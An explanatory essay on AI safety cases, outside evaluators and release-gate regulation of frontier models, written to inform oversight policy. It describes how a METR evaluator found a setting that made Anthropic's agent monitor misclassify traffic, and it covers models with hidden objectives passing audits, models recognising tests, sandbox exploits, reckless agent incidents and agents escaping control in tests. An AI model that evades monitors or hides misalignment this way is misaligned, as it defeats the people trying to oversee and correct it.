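Anthropic's risk reports are the closest published examples. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations Anthropic expected to face under its own policy.

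An internal team and METR each reviewed the pilot report. METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

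By August 2026, the report had grown to 186 pages and covered three kinds of catastrophic risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI began with training, publishing a paper in September on safety documents for reinforcement learning runs. In November, it agreed to show its safety-case documents to Transluce, one of its outside evaluators. This is useful because an outsider who can read the argument can look for its weak points.

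### Can a developer argue its way to any conclusion?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. They can choose which evidence to include and stop looking once the argument seems complete. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi values the existing risk reports because they often reveal embarrassing or alarming things, but he doesn't see how a law could specify such a report in a way that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

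In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which someone other than the developer writes a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. The decision-maker then weighs it against the developer's safety case, as a court would weigh opposing arguments. For Heron, the people writing the risk case would spend their time on steps 2 and 5. They would need the same access as the developer's staff, because without it they could only guess.

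Another complaint is that the level of confidence in these arguments is unclear. Anthropic states its confidence in words, and when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. Verbal ratings also make it hard to see how doubts add up. If a case needed eight independent claims to be true, as many as Anthropic makes about misalignment, and each had a 95% chance, all eight would hold only 66% of the time. At 99% each, they would all hold 92% of the time. Anthropic's claims partly support one another, so this calculation doesn't measure its risk, but readers can't do the right calculation without numerical estimates.

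A rough probability range would be more informative than an adjective. If Anthropic's experts put a claim at between 1% and 10%, a reviewer could at least ask why they didn't put it at 20%. This holds even though, as those who avoid numbers usually argue, nobody has a sound way to measure a model's hidden tendencies, so any number would look more precise than it is.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies don't make the kind of structured, standard claims about safety that an auditor could verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. On this view, plans to "verify" safety cases are premature, and companies should first publish the underlying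 evidence so that others can work out what good standards would look like.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He argues that rigorous research alone could take decades to mature, so critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, so he has a stake in this approach.

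His reply justifies publishing an imperfect safety case, but not relying on one for a release that could do irreversible harm. Still, a written argument gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could disagree so precisely only because Anthropic had stated a threshold and argued about it.

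### Four possible bars

A safety case still needs a bar, and each candidate would pass some models that it shouldn't.

The simplest standard is that testers found no sign of misalignment. This rewards weak testing, since a developer that looks less hard finds less. AI auditing agents found a planted hidden objective in 42% of pooled investigations, so an audit of that quality would pass 58% of models with such an objective. Thorough testers nearly always find something, and are then tempted to narrow what counts as a sign. A standard that covers only hidden goals would also miss recklessness, which Claude Mythos Preview showed in incidents during internal use.

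Requiring only that a new model be no worse than the last one allows old faults to persist, such as the sandbox exploit that Claude Fable 5.1 shared with Fable 5. This standard also doesn't account for the greater damage that a more capable model can do.

A numerical limit on severe failures is firmer, but whether a model meets it depends on which test the developer counts, as the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra showed. Using a rate per task also assumes that failures happen at random. A model with a hidden aim might behave perfectly, and so meet any limit, until it gets an opportunity that neither the tests nor the pilot offers.

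The last candidate standard requires several independent lines of evidence, each of which would probably have caught a misaligned model. If four checks each catch 80% of misaligned models and their misses are unrelated, only one in 625 (0.2⁴) will pass all four. But if 10% of misaligned models can pass every check for the same reason, such as by recognising that they are being tested, at least 10% will pass, more than 60 times as many, even though each check alone still catches 80%.

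The four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI come close to this design. The claims, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that recognizes every test could undermine the evidence for the second claim, but it can't change what its training rewarded. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is weaker evidence if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion.

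This last standard suits hidden misalignment best, provided that someone has used planted flaws to measure how much each line of evidence would catch. It is less effective against a model that is reckless but not malicious, so Heron's developer would also need a numerical limit on severe failures.

### Who has to prove what?

The bar determines how much evidence is enough. The burden of proof determines what happens when there is too little of it to tell.

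OpenAI's position became controversial in March 2025, when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company linked its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to an older belief that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) would arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and argued that it would learn to make each one safe by releasing the one before it.

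Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on social media that OpenAI was rewriting its history. He considered that release an early example of iterative deployment rather than an alternative to it, because the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would treat concerns as alarmist and act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this mentality very dangerous when dealing with advanced AI.

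OpenAI also has a reasonable point, because nobody can prove that a model is harmless, and a developer that had to prove it could never release anything. Amodei likewise concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". But a developer can bear the burden of proof without having to be certain. Heron's developer, for example, has to show that the chance of a severe action succeeding is below 1% before the pilot can start.

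More recently, OpenAI has been stricter about requiring evidence of safety for cybersecurity than for alignment. In August 2026, it restricted internal work on Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But it released Astra even though Apollo's alignment tests had been inconclusive.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends mostly on who would be harmed and whether the developer could undo the harm. A change to a chatbot's tone needs little proof in advance if staff can reverse it within a day, although the GPT-4o update shows that even this can go wrong for many people. An agent with open internet access can harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and Brundage's objection is hard to answer for that kind of release.

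### The developer and the auditors it chooses

The developer knows its model best and can act fastest, but its incentives favour release. An outside auditor can check its work. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Payment is the obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, but there are others. METR took no fee for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on the final text. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to be tactful even when it is unpaid. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI both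 choose who reviews them.

Commercial ties between a developer and its evaluators can go further. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Banking and accounting have rules against such conflicts. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from institutions they have supervised. AI evaluators could adopt similar restrictions. A public body could also choose each company's evaluators and pay them from an industry levy. This second change would matter more because companies could no longer pick a lenient reviewer.

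### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, typically in its offices, with access similar to that of its staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that embedding evaluators is often the only practical way to examine how a company monitors and restricts its internal agents.

The first trial supports them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that anyone was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with only API access would almost certainly have missed it.

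The second trial was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying the agents' findings were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

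Both companies promised more in September. Anthropic began its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four narrower ones on 16 November.

| Arrangement | What evaluators examine | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with offices, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
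| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests and safety-case documents for six weeks | No publication of results about models used only internally |
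| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers work inside the company | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators also differ in their right to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, which requires evaluators to get approval before publishing.

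At OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish two reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

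Altman had promised employee-like access, and critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of it. Thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reproduces a statement to NPR in which OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

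METR's recent publications about Anthropic show how much the terms of a review matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

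The study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper, but its public version left out much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the gaps, but readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish, who accepts this limitation. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

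McCandlish also says that study was separate from the new embedded evaluators, and METR agreed to the misalignment review before those evaluators started. Neither publication therefore shows what the October arrangement can produce, but they show that outsiders with good access can reach a conclusion before the company announces it. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic told the financial regulator that it had met the threshold, though it gave somewhat different grounds.

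Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than either company offers to all its evaluators. They say assessments should run continuously and cover the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions those agents have, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and the company should explain any refusal of a request. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government.

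Exit clauses, which the paper mentions as an option, would undermine much of this by letting a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Developers would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst, so the published reports would give too favourable a picture. If developers must have a way out, evaluators should at least be free to announce when one uses it.

Capacity is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, by comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Charnock and colleagues agree that few organisations are qualified for this work and warn that it may draw staff away from testing models before release. A small team can still find serious flaws, as the single METR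 employee did, but its review provides no evidence that the parts of the company it never reached are safe.

None of these arrangements lets evaluators stop a release, either. Evaluators can embarrass a company that releases a model against their advice, which may be enough while both companies want credit for inviting them.

### A public authority that can block a release

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, September 2024) describes a gradual route to "release gate regulation". At first, developers would only notify the government of large training runs and share their test results. Later, a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the evidence fell short, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Developers might also need the regulator to approve a safety case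 before they start a large training run, much as regulators approve rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments.

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 has some of the same elements. According to the fullest summary, Hot Air's hostile opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test models for risks in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control, and other threats to national security. The government could block training, internal use or release, subject to a defined administrative process. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

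Belfield's regulator must approve a high-risk model before release. Hot Air's summary describes a power to block, which could mean that a model is released unless the regulator objects. Under that rule, a model would be released by default if an overworked agency hadn't finished its tests, and the burden of proof would return to the people who are worried. A bill could avoid this by requiring a written decision before release, with a deadline that pauses while the developer answers questions.

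Critics doubt that a public authority would be competent. If Cotra is right that nobody has an established method for measuring loss-of-control risk, then neither does a regulator, and UK AISI has lost control of agents in its own tests. Thezvi also warns that neither testing nor auditing is guaranteed to have "teeth". But an authority needs to recognise flaws in a developer's argument, not outdo the developer's researchers, and it can hire embedded evaluators to look for those flaws.

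The risk of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Hot Air alleges that Anthropic has financial and personal ties to many of the organisations that would do the testing, so regulation would put the company's friends in charge of its rivals. The piece is partisan and assumes bad motives, but there are few qualified evaluators, and several already work with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, who objects that Amodei offers no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch and expects the large developers to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Rotating evaluators between companies, publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals would reduce these risks but not remove them.

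A release gate's effect on competition depends on which companies it covers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage and to avoid creating a system that could concentrate power in a few firms. A uniform gate helps with the first aim because careless developers can no longer gain time by skipping tests. Covering small companies would make it harder to avoid concentrating power, so the gate should apply only to models near the frontier.

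Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a system without a gatekeeper. Developers would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, victims could seek compensation in court under existing liability law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. This avoids capture and requires little of officials. But courts act only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay adequate compensation for a catastrophe. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants both liability and regulation. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the rules could still be sued, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas.

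Others think a gate isn't enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. A ban is the right policy if no evidence could ever be sufficient for such systems, because testing would then only give them official approval. But if evidence could become sufficient, a permanent ban would also keep out safe systems. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can establish step 2 of Heron's case for a much more capable model.

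A strong federal law seems unlikely soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

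Developers could narrow the gap in the meantime. California already requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A company could commit in its framework not to release a frontier model until embedded evaluators have published their view of the safety case. The state could then penalise the company for releasing a model before they had done so, although the evaluators still couldn't veto the release and the company could later amend the framework.
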